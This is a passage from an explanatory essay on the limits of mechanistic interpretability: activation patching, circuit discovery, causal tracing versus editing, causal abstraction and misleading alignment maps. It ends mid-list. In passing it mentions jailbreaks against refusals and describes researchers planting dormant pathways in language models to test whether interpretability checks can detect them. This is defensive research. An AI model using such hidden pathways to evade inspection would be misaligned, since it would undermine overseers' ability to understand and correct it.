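Researchers who study people face a similar problem when they must construct a mediator value they can't observe. Fernandes Machado, Voitsitska and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Transport for Causal Mediation Analysis*, propose changing each person's mediators as little as possible while making the group's values match those of the other treatment group. The method changes multiple mediators in causal order, so that each stays consistent with the ones that influence it. This is meant to avoid creating imaginary people with impossible combinations of traits. The researchers accept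 that, without assumptions such as sequential ignorability, their method describes differences between groups, not causal effects.

### What happens on either side of the mediator

Suppose the lender finds a group of activations that carries nearly all of the postcode's effect on the refusal, and that this group closely tracks local house prices. Suppose also that there is no interaction with the rest of the network. The lender would then know where to look for a fault and where a correction might work.

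The indirect effect shows only that these activations carry the influence of the postcode, so we need separate evidence that they stand for house prices. Vig and colleagues faced the same issue with the three heads that had the largest indirect effects in the sentences about nurses and farmers. To get an idea of what the heads did, they looked at which words each one attended to. One focused on the person who fitted the stereotype, another on the words after that person, and the third on the other person.

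Even if the label is right, the lender has only replaced one arrow, from postcode to refusal, with two shorter ones that meet at the estimated price, and still doesn't know the steps behind either. Adding more mediators would narrow the gaps but lead back towards the complete printout. Two networks could have the same mediator and the same direct and indirect effects even if one looks up prices by district and the other estimates them from the race of each district's residents.

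## What changing a network's internal states can show

Activation patching copies an activation from one run of a network into another and measures how the output changes. Vig and colleagues used it to trace gender bias in GPT-2, and researchers now rely on it for many of their claims about how language models work.

### One patch, step by step

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) explains the method with a model that completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". To test whether one attention head matters for the answer, a researcher:

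1. runs the model on the Eiffel Tower sentence and saves the head's activation;
2. runs it on the Colosseum sentence and records the score gap, here the score for "Paris" minus the score for "Rome";
3. runs the Colosseum sentence again, overwrites the head's activation with the saved one, lets the later layers run as usual, and records the gap again.

Suppose the gap is 4 for the Eiffel Tower sentence, −4 for the Colosseum sentence, and 2 after the patch. The patch has moved the gap by 6 points out of a possible 8:

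(2 − (−4)) / (4 − (−4)) = 0.75.

This is the natural indirect effect through the head, as a share of the total effect. It would be just as large whether the head held the name of the landmark, which later layers then looked up, or already held the city. To help distinguish these possibilities, the researcher could patch the same activation into a second prompt, "The Colosseum was finished in the year". The answer should move towards 1889 if the head holds the landmark, but not if it holds only the city.

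The result also depends on the second run. Some researchers create this run by adding random noise to the numbers that represent the first sentence's words, instead of using a second sentence. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) varied the amount of noise in GPT-2 small and found that different parts of the network appeared important, because each amount of noise creates a different comparison and so measures a different effect.

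### A circuit for choosing a name

The best-known circuit found with such methods is the one for the names task, in which GPT-2 small reads that Mary and John went to a shop and that John gave a drink to someone, and has to supply the name "Mary". Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) described their study, *Interpretability in the Wild*, as the largest attempt so far to explain a natural behaviour of a language model from start to finish. Over 100,000 such sentences, the model's score for the right name was on average 3.56 higher than for the wrong one, and the right name scored higher 99.3% of the time.

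The researchers worked backwards from the output. They used a refinement called path patching, which changes what a head sends along chosen connections and leaves everything else it sends alone. The replacement activations came from the same sentences with three unrelated names, so that no name appeared twice. This is what they found, from the end of the network to the beginning:

- **Copying.** Three late heads attend mostly to "Mary" and copy the name to the output. To check that they copy names in general, the researchers applied the heads' weights to many other names. The name that went in was among the top five results more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.
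- **Suppressing.** Four earlier heads steer the copying heads away from "John". When the researchers patched these four, the copying heads paid more attention to "John".
- **Detecting repeats.** Still earlier heads notice that "John" has occurred before and pass on where it first appeared.

Two patching experiments suggest that the last step passes on mainly the name's position, rather than the name itself. Patching in the repeat detectors' output from sentences with altered positions reduced the score gap at least 88% as much as patching the four suppressing heads did. Patching it in from sentences with different names in the same positions had less than 8% of that effect. This is much stronger evidence of a mechanism than a list of important heads, because it tests what information one part passes to the next.

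The researchers then replaced every head outside the circuit with its average activation. The remaining 26 heads kept 87% of the original score gap. But disabling all three copying heads reduced the gap by only 5%, because other heads that don't normally copy the name started copying it. A tester who only removed the copying heads would have concluded that they hardly mattered, much as testing one input at a time made a low income look irrelevant to a refusal.

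To check whether the circuit was missing anything else, the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then compared the results. The results stayed close when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal left the two 3.09 points apart, 87% of the original gap. So the circuit leaves out parts that can have a large effect on the output. A simpler circuit without the backup heads had done about as well as the full circuit on the first test, so that test alone can establish little.

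The account did make a useful prediction. If the model finds the right name by looking for a repeat, repeating both names should confuse it. The researchers inserted an extra sentence that mentioned Mary a second time, for example by saying that she had enjoyed her day, and the model then preferred the wrong name 23% of the time. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, it did so only 0.4% of the time. (The researchers admit that someone could have thought of these passages without knowing the circuit.)

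Large gaps remain. The researchers could not explain why the suppressing heads attend to the words they do. They also left out the feed-forward layers (the blocks of ordinary units between the layers of attention heads), even though the model can't do the task when all but the first are disabled. GPT-2 small, with 124 million weights, is also tiny by current standards.

### Decoding, intervening and reasoning about one prompt

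Joshi and colleagues use a model's refusals of harmful requests to show which claims different kinds of evidence support. A researcher might train a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from the activations at one layer whether the model will refuse. If the probe succeeds, the researcher can say that refusal can be decoded from that layer, but not that the layer computes the refusal or that the model uses the information there. Joshi and colleagues cite research on BERT, an older Google language model, in which probes could read a word's part of speech from the model's activations with more than 97% accuracy, yet removing the information such probes relied on hardly affected the model's predictions.

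An intervention that changes how often the model refuses shows only an effect under the conditions tested. The model might refuse just as often without the part that was changed, since other parts may do the same job, as the backup heads did in the names task. The result also does not show that the intervention will work on new jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals.

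The last kind of question concerns a single prompt. For example, after a jailbreak works, a researcher may want to know what change to the activations would have made the model refuse. Joshi and colleagues accept that an answer can hold for that run without applying to any other prompt.

Researchers often use words that suggest more than their evidence supports. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as stronger than the method allowed. Typically, these claims said that a part "encodes" something, or called a set of parts "the circuit", based on a patching experiment. The count depends on how people read such words, and Joshi and colleagues attribute the problem to a young field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable findings.

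Joshi and colleagues also call counterfactual claims about a model's output "largely unverifiable" without controlled supervision. They discuss a model that has just completed the Eiffel Tower sentence with "Paris", and ask what it would have said if its fifth layer had taken the value it has for the Colosseum. In their view, activation patching changes the layer, but a counterfactual also requires inferring the background conditions of that particular run and recalculating with them held fixed. Patching, they argue, lacks the structural causal model needed for those two steps.

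But the network is itself such a model, and a tester can save its whole background, which is the prompt and any random draws. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) notes that the output is deterministic once the input and the intervention are fixed. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) carries out all three steps on simple networks by changing the input and passing it through the unchanged network. To find out what the network would have output with a different fifth layer, we can rerun it on the same prompt with that layer overwritten.

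The claim is therefore too strong for questions about particular activations in a model that someone can run, but it is more convincing for questions about concepts. "Would the model have refused if it had recognised the request as harmful?" has no clear answer until someone decides which activations amount to recognising harm, and different choices may give different answers. Asking whether an attention head was necessary raises a similar problem, because we can replace its activation with zero, with an average, or with its value from another prompt. Rerunning the model shows the effect of each replacement, but we have to decide on other grounds which replacement fits the question.

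### Where a fact is and where to change it

Once a lender has found the activations that carry a postcode's influence, they seem the obvious place to correct it. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested this assumption on facts stored in language models.

They started from causal tracing, an existing method for locating facts in a model. In one example, a model gives "Seattle" a probability of 92.3% after "The Space Needle is in the city of". Adding noise to "The Space Needle" cuts this to 0.1%. The researcher then restores the original activations a few layers at a time and concludes that the layers that bring "Seattle" back carry the fact. Causal tracing's developers had used it to choose where to apply ROME, a method that rewrites some of the weights in one layer so that the model states a chosen falsehood.

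Hase and colleagues took 652 facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, completed correctly. For each fact, they compared how strongly tracing pointed to a layer with how well an edit at that layer worked. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%.

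These percentages probably exaggerate the contrast. Except at the last layer, the average edit achieved more than 96% of the greatest possible improvement at every layer the researchers tried, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But this success also undermines the assumption, because if an edit works almost anywhere, its success in one place is poor evidence that the fact was stored there.

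The researchers also tried to erase facts, to strengthen them, and to make the model give the right answer to a noisy prompt like those used in tracing. Even then, tracing explained at most an extra 3.2% of the variation. They conclude that tracing shows where a model carries a fact, but not where best to intervene to change it. They suggest that many layers could store a given fact and that some of them happen to do so.

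Later work mostly supports this caution. In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) developed a way to find the best possible edit at a given location. In one of their examples, the best edits at random locations worked as well as training the whole model to behave as intended. They conclude that a successful edit provides little or no evidence that its location encodes the behaviour.

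Tracing the same fact can point to different layers depending on the wording. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris using three wordings. The result was layer 16 for "is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for "remains the most iconic structure in".

How well tracing identifies the best layers to edit also differs from model to model, so researchers have to check it for each one. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that learn to fill in hidden words, whereas GPT-style models predict the next word. In LLaDA, the layers that tracing picked out were also the best ones to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working in later layers where tracing found little.

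### Reaching the right answer by an unused route

Makelov and colleagues suggest why edits can work in a place that doesn't hold the fact. Their explanation involves a finer kind of patch. Many researchers think that networks store features as directions, meaning weighted combinations of many activations. A researcher can replace the value along one direction and leave the rest of the activation alone. If v is a direction of length 1, and p_A and p_B are the values along it in the two runs, then

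patched activation = activation in run B + (p_A − p_B) v.

Suppose a layer has two units. The first is 2 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, but it has no effect on later layers. The second is 0 for both, but raising it to 1 would make the model answer "Paris". The information the model normally uses bypasses this layer.

| | Unit 1 (ignored) | Unit 2 (dormant) | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
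| Eiffel Tower | 2 | 0 | Paris |
| Colosseum | 0 | 0 | Rome |
| Colosseum, both units copied | 2 | 0 | Rome |
| Colosseum, patched along the diagonal | 1 | 1 | **Paris** |

Copying both units doesn't change the answer, which is correct because the layer plays no part in producing it. The diagonal direction gives both units equal weight. Its value is √2 for the Eiffel Tower and 0 for the Colosseum, so the patch adds √2 × (1/√2, 1/√2) = (1, 1). This activates the dormant unit, and the model outputs "Paris". A researcher who looked only at the output would think that the diagonal stores the landmark's location.

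Makelov and colleagues found a real case in GPT-2 small. They used alignment search, which automatically looks for the direction whose replacement best produces the intended answer. In one feed-forward layer, the search found a direction that seemed to record the positions of the names in the names task, but that layer contributes almost nothing to the circuit. The search also found a direction in the residual stream, the running total that every layer reads from and adds to, and further tests confirmed that the model uses this one. They also showed that a patch along one direction is roughly equivalent to a ROME-style edit, so an edit can work by opening a dormant route even if the layer does not store the fact.

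In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under this definition. They attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

The example can also be described as genuine cancellation, in which each of the layer's two diagonals carries the landmark's location and the two cancel each other out, as the birth-control pill's two effects on thrombosis did. Makelov and colleagues accept that such pairs are possible. But they think nearly every feed-forward layer between two communicating parts contains a direction that passes the patching test, and they find it implausible that all of these directions belong to genuine cancelling pairs. Both descriptions are consistent with the arithmetic, but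 the patch did give the second unit a value it never has when the model runs normally.

### Harmless and harmful departures

*Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) examines how often interventions produce unnatural activations. Suppose all the natural activations of two units lie within a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). A patch that takes the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1), both on the circle's edge, produces (1, 1), which is outside it. Grant and colleagues prove that this kind of patching eventually produces a point outside the natural region for almost any shape. They also found unnatural activations in practice with three common methods: adding the average difference between two groups, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and alignment search.

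A departure is harmless for many purposes if it doesn't affect later layers. They call it pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output under the intervention. They illustrate this with a network of three units, which chooses class A if the units' total is above zero and class B otherwise. To make the network classify B inputs as A, the researcher adds the average difference between the two classes to the activations that feed these units.

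| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First A input | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second A input | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Either B input | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First B input, shifted | 0 | 0 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| Second B input, shifted | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Both shifted inputs are now classified as A, so the intervention appears completely successful. But the first is classified as A through unit 3, which is inactive for every natural input, while the second is classified as A through a unit that is also active for natural A inputs.

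An intervention can also do damage that appears only in other contexts. When Grant and colleagues extended the example, the same shift produced the intended answer in one setting and an unrelated third class in another.

Whether a departure from natural activations does harm depends on the claim. Someone who only wants to control the model may not care which route the change takes through the network, but the route matters if the claim is about how the model normally works. Grant and colleagues added a term to alignment search that penalises unnatural activations, which reduced the departures in a language model with 7 billion weights without making the search less accurate. But the term reduces harmless and harmful departures alike, and they acknowledge that they have no general way to distinguish them.

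### Planting silent pathways

In an ordinary network, nobody knows which successful interventions took a natural route. Liu and Chen (2026) solved this problem in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* by adding their own hidden pathways to real language models. They ran 1,405,500 interventions on GPT-2 small, two sizes of Pythia (1.4 and 6.9 billion weights) and Qwen2.5-7B. The models had to choose between "is" and "are" after phrases like "The keys near the cabinet", or between "he" and "she" after phrases like "The king from Paris said that".

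Each planted unit computes

a = max(0, u·x − b),

where x is the input to one of the later layers, u is a direction, and b is a threshold just above the highest value of u·x on any of the test prompts. The unit therefore stays at zero on all of them, and the model's answers don't change. An intervention that pushes x far enough along u switches the unit on. Liu and Chen planted 24 such units at a time. To find out whether a successful intervention had depended on them, they switched the units off and checked whether the answer flipped back.

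There were four types of pathway. The first wrote directly to the output, the second drove a single existing unit, and the third drove 64. The fourth, called in-range, drove 128 existing units but kept each within its natural range, so only their combination was unusual.

In tests by Liu and Chen, measuring how far an altered activation lies from natural ones did not reliably catch such cases. They tested several distance measures on successful interventions only. They scored each measure by how often it rated an intervention that had needed the planted pathway as less natural than one that hadn't, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. Two standard measures, the distance to the nearest natural activation and a local version that allows for the shape of the natural data, never scored above 0.62. For "he" and "she" they scored between 0.21 and 0.46 in every model, so the interventions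 that had needed the planted pathway tended to look more natural than those that hadn't. A likely reason is that a planted pathway lets a small, ordinary-looking change alter the model's choice, while the natural pathway often needs a larger one. Two other distance measures sometimes did better, but not consistently.

In their own test, Liu and Chen repeat the intervention while keeping each later feed-forward unit within the range it has in natural runs that give the same answer. If much of the score gap disappears, the decision depended on unnatural activity. A second version first moves each layer's activations as a whole towards similar natural ones, which might catch unusual combinations of activations. The table gives the range of scores over the four models.

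| Planted pathway and task | Distance to nearest natural activation | Keeping units in range | Also correcting combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First three types, "he"/"she" | 0.21–0.44 | 0.82–0.94 | 0.82–0.93 |
| First three types, "is"/"are" | 0.22–0.62 | 0.88–1.00 | 0.87–0.99 |
| In-range, "he"/"she" | 0.25–0.46 | 0.39–0.70 | 0.48–0.85 |
| In-range, "is"/"are" | 0.20–0.54 | 0.63–0.94 | 0.75–0.90 |

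The high scores in the first two rows are less impressive than they look, because those pathways push units out of their natural range, which is what the test detects. Liu and Chen treat these rows as a sanity check and the in-range pathways as the real challenge. The second version did fairly well on the in-range pathways in both Pythia models, but for "he" and "she" it was close to guessing in GPT-2 (0.57) and Qwen2.5-7B (0.48). Liu and Chen consider the problem unsolved.

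Automatic searches also tended to find the planted pathways. When Liu and Chen ran alignment search for "he" and "she" on models with one of the first three types of pathway, 81–100% of its successes depended mainly on the planted units. When they barred the search from the directions that carried most of the natural signal, it still found successful interventions, and most of those also used the planted units. In GPT-2, a penalty for unnatural activity in later layers cut the share of the unrestricted search's successes that depended on the pathways from nearly all to under 5%. But at least 92% of the restricted search's remaining successes for "he" and "she" still depended on them. A high success rate from such a search is therefore weak evidence about how a model normally works.

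### How often ordinary models show the problem

The planted pathways show only that the problem can occur. To see how common it is, Liu and Chen applied their test to the same four models without any additions. They counted a success as suspect if the contribution from unnatural activity was larger than a typical natural score gap. In GPT-2 and Pythia, no standard method had more than 0.8% suspect successes on any task, and most combinations of method and task had none. They also ran alignment search in the larger Pythia model, where the only directions it could not use were the strongest component of the activations and the direction found by an earlier search. None of its 2,232 successes was suspect. Liu and Chen think the genuine signal probably extends over more directions than the search had to avoid, a point they credit to Wu and colleagues.

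Standard methods again produced no suspect cases in Qwen2.5-7B, but the results differed when the researchers barred the search from the strongest component. Of the search's 154 successes on "is" and "are", 49 were suspect, as were 10 of 71 on "he" and "she". Barring four components gave similar shares. All of these cases came from interventions on the last word of the prompt and involved normally active units pushed outside their usual range. Liu and Chen call them candidates because nobody knows the right answer for an unmodified model. Forcing units back into range can also cause compensating changes in later layers, which would make the dependence look greater than it is.

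The low rates in GPT-2 and Pythia have a similar limit. In models with planted pathways, the same threshold detected 80–94% of wrong-route successes of the first three types, but at most 2.6% of those that used in-range pathways. The test also covers only feed-forward units at the last word, so it would miss a hidden route through the attention heads. These results make it unlikely that standard patching on these tasks often works by pushing single units to unnatural values. They provide very little evidence about whether it works through unusual combinations of normal values.

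### Stating the assumptions

A claim that patching has revealed a mechanism therefore depends on assumptions that the patch doesn't test. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three: the circuit includes every route that matters, the patch doesn't activate a normally inactive one, and the chosen score captures the behaviour in question. They want researchers who make causal claims to list such assumptions, test at least one, and say how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed.

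To find out whether researchers already do this, they audited ten papers. None had a section devoted to these assumptions, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a measure of success, such as how much of a behaviour a circuit preserves, as support for a causal claim without saying what else had to be true.

The audit is weak evidence about the field as a whole. Lin and Liu chose the ten papers deliberately rather than at random, and only one person coded them. Two people then coded 30 papers and again found no dedicated section, but they worked from abstracts and basic details such as title and venue, where such a section would be unlikely to appear. They also often disagreed about how fully a paper disclosed its assumptions.

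Some of the audit's coding is also debatable. The audit records no test in the names-task paper that could have counted against the paper's claims. But Wang, Variengien and colleagues searched for sets of heads that would show their circuit to be incomplete, found some, and reported that the circuit had failed this test.

The proposal doesn't depend on the audit's numbers, because readers need to know the assumptions regardless of how many papers already state them. But stating an assumption doesn't make it testable. Researchers who want to show that a patch didn't activate a dormant pathway can now use Liu and Chen's test, but even if it detects no such activation, in-range pathways remain a possible explanation.

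## When a network can be said to run a particular algorithm

Suppose a researcher thinks that the lender's model estimates what a house is worth and then compares the estimate with the loan. One successful patch isn't enough to support this. If certain activations represent the estimate, replacing them with those from a more expensive house's file should change the decision exactly as a higher estimate would, whatever else is in the file being decided on. Causal abstraction generalizes this test by checking whether a simple algorithm and a network respond alike to matching interventions.

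### Translating between a network and an algorithm

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, treat both the network and the algorithm as structural causal models and connect them with two translations. One, τ, turns a state of the network into a state of the algorithm, for example by reading certain activations as "high estimate". The other, ω, turns an intervention on the network into an intervention on the algorithm. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if, for every intervention i that ω covers,

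τ(network run under i) = algorithm run under ω(i).

We get the same result whether we intervene on the network and then translate the outcome, or translate the intervention and carry it out on the algorithm.

Their example comes from psychology. Someone sees two pairs of pictures and has to say whether the pairs match in the same way. The answer is yes if both pairs are identical or if neither is, and no if only one is. Researchers have used this task to test abstract thinking in infants and animals. Humans and chimpanzees can do it, but pigeons have not shown that they can. An obvious algorithm has three steps:

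- Set B₁ to 1 if the first pair is identical, and to 0 otherwise.
- Set B₂ to 1 if the second pair is identical, and to 0 otherwise.
- Answer yes if B₁ = B₂.

Now code each picture as 0 or 1 and call the four inputs x₁ to x₄. Geiger and colleagues' network has two hidden layers of four units. The units of the first layer compute

max(0, x₁ − x₂), max(0, x₂ − x₁), max(0, x₃ − x₄) and max(0, x₄ − x₃).

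If the first pair is identical, the first two units are both 0. If not, one of them is 1. Let p be the sum of these two units and q the sum of the other two. The second layer computes max(0, p − q), max(0, q − p), p and q. The output unit gives these four numbers the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, so its activation is

Y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

We read Y = 0 as yes and anything higher as no.

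| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Y | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| identical | identical | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| different | identical | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | no |
| identical | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | no |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | yes |

To translate the network into the algorithm, we set B₁ to 1 if the first two units of the first layer are equal, and B₂ to 1 if the other two are equal. The second layer has no counterpart in the algorithm.

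One test of the translation uses the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, where only the first pair is identical, and 1, 0, 0, 0, where only the second pair is. The answer to both is no. The network then runs on the first input again, but with the values of its first two units copied from the second input's run. In the algorithm, the matching change sets B₁ to 0. B₂ is already 0, so the answer should become yes. In the network, p and q are now both 1, so Y is 0 and the answer is yes. Neither input gives this answer by itself, so the network can't have produced it just by passing on the second input's answer.

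The match holds only for activations that some input produces. If we set both of the first two units to 1, which no input does, the translation maps these values to an identical pair, but the network adds them to get p = 2 and treats the pair as different.

### What a perfect score means

Researchers usually measure how well a network matches a proposed algorithm with interchange intervention accuracy. This is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm give the same output, when the corresponding value is swapped in both. A Stanford AI Lab blog post uses the example of a network that adds three numbers, with a proposed algorithm that adds the first two and then the third. For the input 1, 3, 5, the output is 9. Suppose we replace the activation that supposedly holds the first sum with its value from a run on 4, 5, 6. The first sum is now 9, so the output should be 9 + 5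 = 14. A network that always adds correctly can still fail this test, because it may combine the numbers in another order.

A perfect score means that, in every swap tested, the chosen activations affected the output as the algorithm's variable would. This is much stronger evidence than one successful patch, because the swaps cover many combinations of inputs and the algorithm specifies the right output for each. A different algorithm might still score just as well. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, regard such a match as necessary but not sufficient for the network to run the algorithm.

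The algorithm with the highest score isn't always the best explanation. Geiger and colleagues imagine a network that follows a three-step algorithm, except that it treats one pair of different pictures as identical. An algorithm that included this exception would fit the network perfectly. But the simpler algorithm may be more useful, because it lets us describe the network's answer for that pair as a mistake and say which step went wrong.

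### Finding the variables

In the network above, each variable has its own units. Trained networks usually spread a variable over many units and use the same units for several variables. When researchers trained a network on the task with two pairs, they found no groups of units that served as B₁ and B₂. They did find the variables after rotating the activations, which means describing a layer by new coordinates, each a weighted combination of its units. An alignment map is the rule that specifies which activations stand for which variable.

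They found the rotation with distributed alignment search, the method behind several of the misleading directions in the last section. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, describe how it works. The researcher chooses an algorithm, a layer, and the number of new coordinates that each variable will get. A computer then starts with an arbitrary rotation and repeats these steps:

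1. Run the network on two inputs and rotate the layer's activations in both runs.
2. Copy the variable's coordinates from the second run into the first, rotate back, and let the later layers run as usual.
3. Compare the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap.
4. Adjust the rotation to make that answer more likely, leaving the network's own weights alone.

Finally, the researcher measures the score on pairs of inputs that the search didn't use. The search adjusts the map until the outputs are correct, without checking how the network produces them.

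### Thousands of explanations for one small network

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) examined how many explanations of one network can pass the usual tests. They trained a network to compute XOR, the function that programs A and B use to flag incomplete files. It had two hidden layers of three units each, so a computer could check every part of it. They tried both strategies that researchers commonly use.

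One strategy is to find a circuit first and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible part of the network by deleting the rest, and found 85 circuits that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to label each circuit's units as logical steps, such as AND or OR, that agreed with the units' activations. The circuits had an average of 535.8 such interpretations each, or 45,543 in total.

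The other strategy begins with the algorithm. The researchers took two candidate algorithms for XOR and tried to match their steps to every possible group of units. Both algorithms had mappings with a perfect interchange score. In total, 159 of these were "minimal", a count that excludes mappings already contained in broader ones.

These totals probably overstate the number of different explanations. A working circuit with an added connection that doesn't change its answers counts as another circuit. A part that works alone also may not be the part the whole network relies on. But two algorithms with perfect scores are enough to show that a perfect score doesn't identify which algorithm the network runs.

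The number of explanations increased with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median rose from 38 to 910,000 when the researchers began with the circuit, and from 8 to 3,700 when they began with the algorithm. The circuit figures are underestimates, because there were too many large circuits to test them all. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one minimal mapping, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit.

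When the researchers trained networks with three units per layer on more logical functions, the number of explanations fell from one function to four, then showed no clear change up to six. They had expected a decrease because a network that performs more tasks has less spare capacity. Language models perform a very wide range of tasks, so the counts from toy networks may not apply to them.

Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers. This is weak evidence about large models, because they made those layers only three units wide so they could search them. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why it would.

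### Fitting any algorithm to any network

More flexible alignment maps make the problem worse. Geiger and colleagues show this with a second program for the two-pair task. It works out the final answer (D₂) in a single step from all four pictures. It also records whether the first pair is identical (D₁) but never uses that record, and no step checks the second pair by itself.

Even so, we can tell from D₁ and D₂ whether the second pair is identical, because it is identical exactly when D₁ = D₂. An alignment map can therefore translate D₁ and D₂ into the B₁ and B₂ of the three-step algorithm, and back again. Suppose only the first pair is identical, so D₁ = 1 and D₂ = 0. These translate to B₁ = 1 and B₂ = 0. If we copy in B₁ = 0 from another input, B₁ and B₂ are both 0. Translating back gives D₁ = 0 and D₂ = 1, so the program outputs yes. The three-step algorithm gives the same answer as the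 program after this swap and every other one. But the translation compared the pairs, and the program only passed on the result.

In what are now called triviality arguments, Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that if an object runs a program whenever its states can be matched to the program's states in some way, then even a rock might count as running almost any program. A common response was to require that the object also have the right parts and respond correctly to interventions. Causal abstraction has the same requirements.

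Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove that this demand isn't enough when any reversible alignment map is allowed. Every algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

- The possible inputs can be listed one after another, as pieces of text can.
- Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
- In every layer, some setting of the activations leads to each possible output.
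- The network has enough room for the algorithm's variables, in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

Roughly speaking, the map can work as a lookup table. Each input produces distinct activations in every layer, so the mixture from a swap contains enough information to identify both inputs. The map can then translate that mixture back into whatever activations make the network give the algorithm's answer.

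Sutter, Minder and colleagues also tested whether a computer could learn such maps in practice. For the task with Mary and John, they used an algorithm that checks which of the two names appears again and outputs the other. With a small reversible neural network as the alignment map, the score reached 100% on untrained language models that couldn't do the task. This goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. For the task with two pairs, an untrained network scored above 80%.

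The learned maps couldn't fit every algorithm. One algorithm for the task with two pairs copies the first item and does everything else in a single step, and its score stayed near 50% even with the flexible map and a trained network. When the researchers trained the map on only 1,000 examples, it fitted those examples more than 99% of the time, so they think the map was too small to store the full lookup table. The danger in any particular experiment is therefore smaller than the theorem implies, but the random language models show that it is real.

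### How gender can seem to control a verb

*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that rotations and other linear maps can mislead, even though they can't store an arbitrary lookup table.

Their thought experiment begins with a language model that correctly writes "is" after singular subjects and "are" after plural ones. Someone adds a unit whose activation is −1 when the subject is male and +1 when it is female. The unit has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect anything. An alignment search can still produce the false result that the subject's gender controls the verb, by combining the inert unit with the direction that does control the verb.

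The arithmetic shows why some linear maps are riskier than others. When we swap a single coordinate, the result always has the form

patched = base + [r · (source − base)] w.

Here the map measures the difference between the two runs along the direction r and makes the change along the direction w. In a rotation, r and w must be the same direction, but in other linear maps they can differ as long as r · w = 1.

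Suppose that the model writes "is" when the value along the verb direction is below 0 and "are" when it is above 0, and that singular subjects set this value to −3. We run the model on "The man next to the counter" and copy in the supposed gender variable from "The woman next to the counter".

| | Inert gender unit | Verb direction | Verb |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Man", normal run | −1 | −3 | is |
| "Man", patched with the best rotation | 0 | −2 | is |
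| "Man", patched with another linear map | 1 | 7 | **are** |

The rotation reads and writes along the diagonal, which adds 1 to both numbers. No rotation can add more than that to the verb direction here. The other map reads only the inert unit, where the two sentences differ by 2, and writes along w = (1, 5), which adds 2 to the first number and 10 to the second. If both sentences were about men, the difference would be 0 and the map would change nothing, as we would expect if gender controlled the verb.

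The rotation fails in this example only because −3 is too far from the boundary. If singular subjects put the verb direction at −0.5, adding 1 would be enough. Sutter, Yao and colleagues prove that both kinds of map can produce such false variables, which they call parasite features, although rotations need stricter conditions. For either kind of map, one direction must separate the inputs cleanly into two groups, another must control the output, and the groups must be compact enough.

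Parasite features resemble the hidden pathways in the last section, but they don't need a dormant part of the network. The model uses the verb direction all the time, so a patch may produce activations that are normal for other sentences. A check for unnatural activations could therefore miss it.

### Parasites in real models

To see whether parasite features occur in practice, the researchers used a map only slightly more flexible than a rotation, which rotates a layer's activations and then applies a linear map to just two of the new coordinates. They looked for a variable that gives male subjects a singular verb and female subjects a plural one, a rule that no competent English model follows.

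In Pythia-1b, their main test model, gender swaps changed the verb strongly with this map, and more than they did with a rotation. In Qwen2-1.5b, the best swap raised the odds of the intended verb about 17-fold with the new map and about 8-fold with a rotation. In GPT-2 medium, both maps raised the odds about 12-fold. The researchers leave open whether the rotations in GPT-2 medium also found parasites.

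Nobody would believe that gender controls the verb in this way, so this parasite won't mislead anyone. The second experiment tested a more believable variable. Llama-3.1-8B adds two-digit numbers with more than 99% accuracy, and researchers had proposed that it uses a "carry the one" variable, as children do at school. If the variable exists, copying its value from 18 + 11, where nothing is carried, into 27 + 64, where a one is carried, should change the answer from 91 to 81. Earlier researchers had failed to find the variable with rotations, but the slightly more flexible map found one that changed the answers as predicted.

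Three further results suggest that this variable is a parasite:

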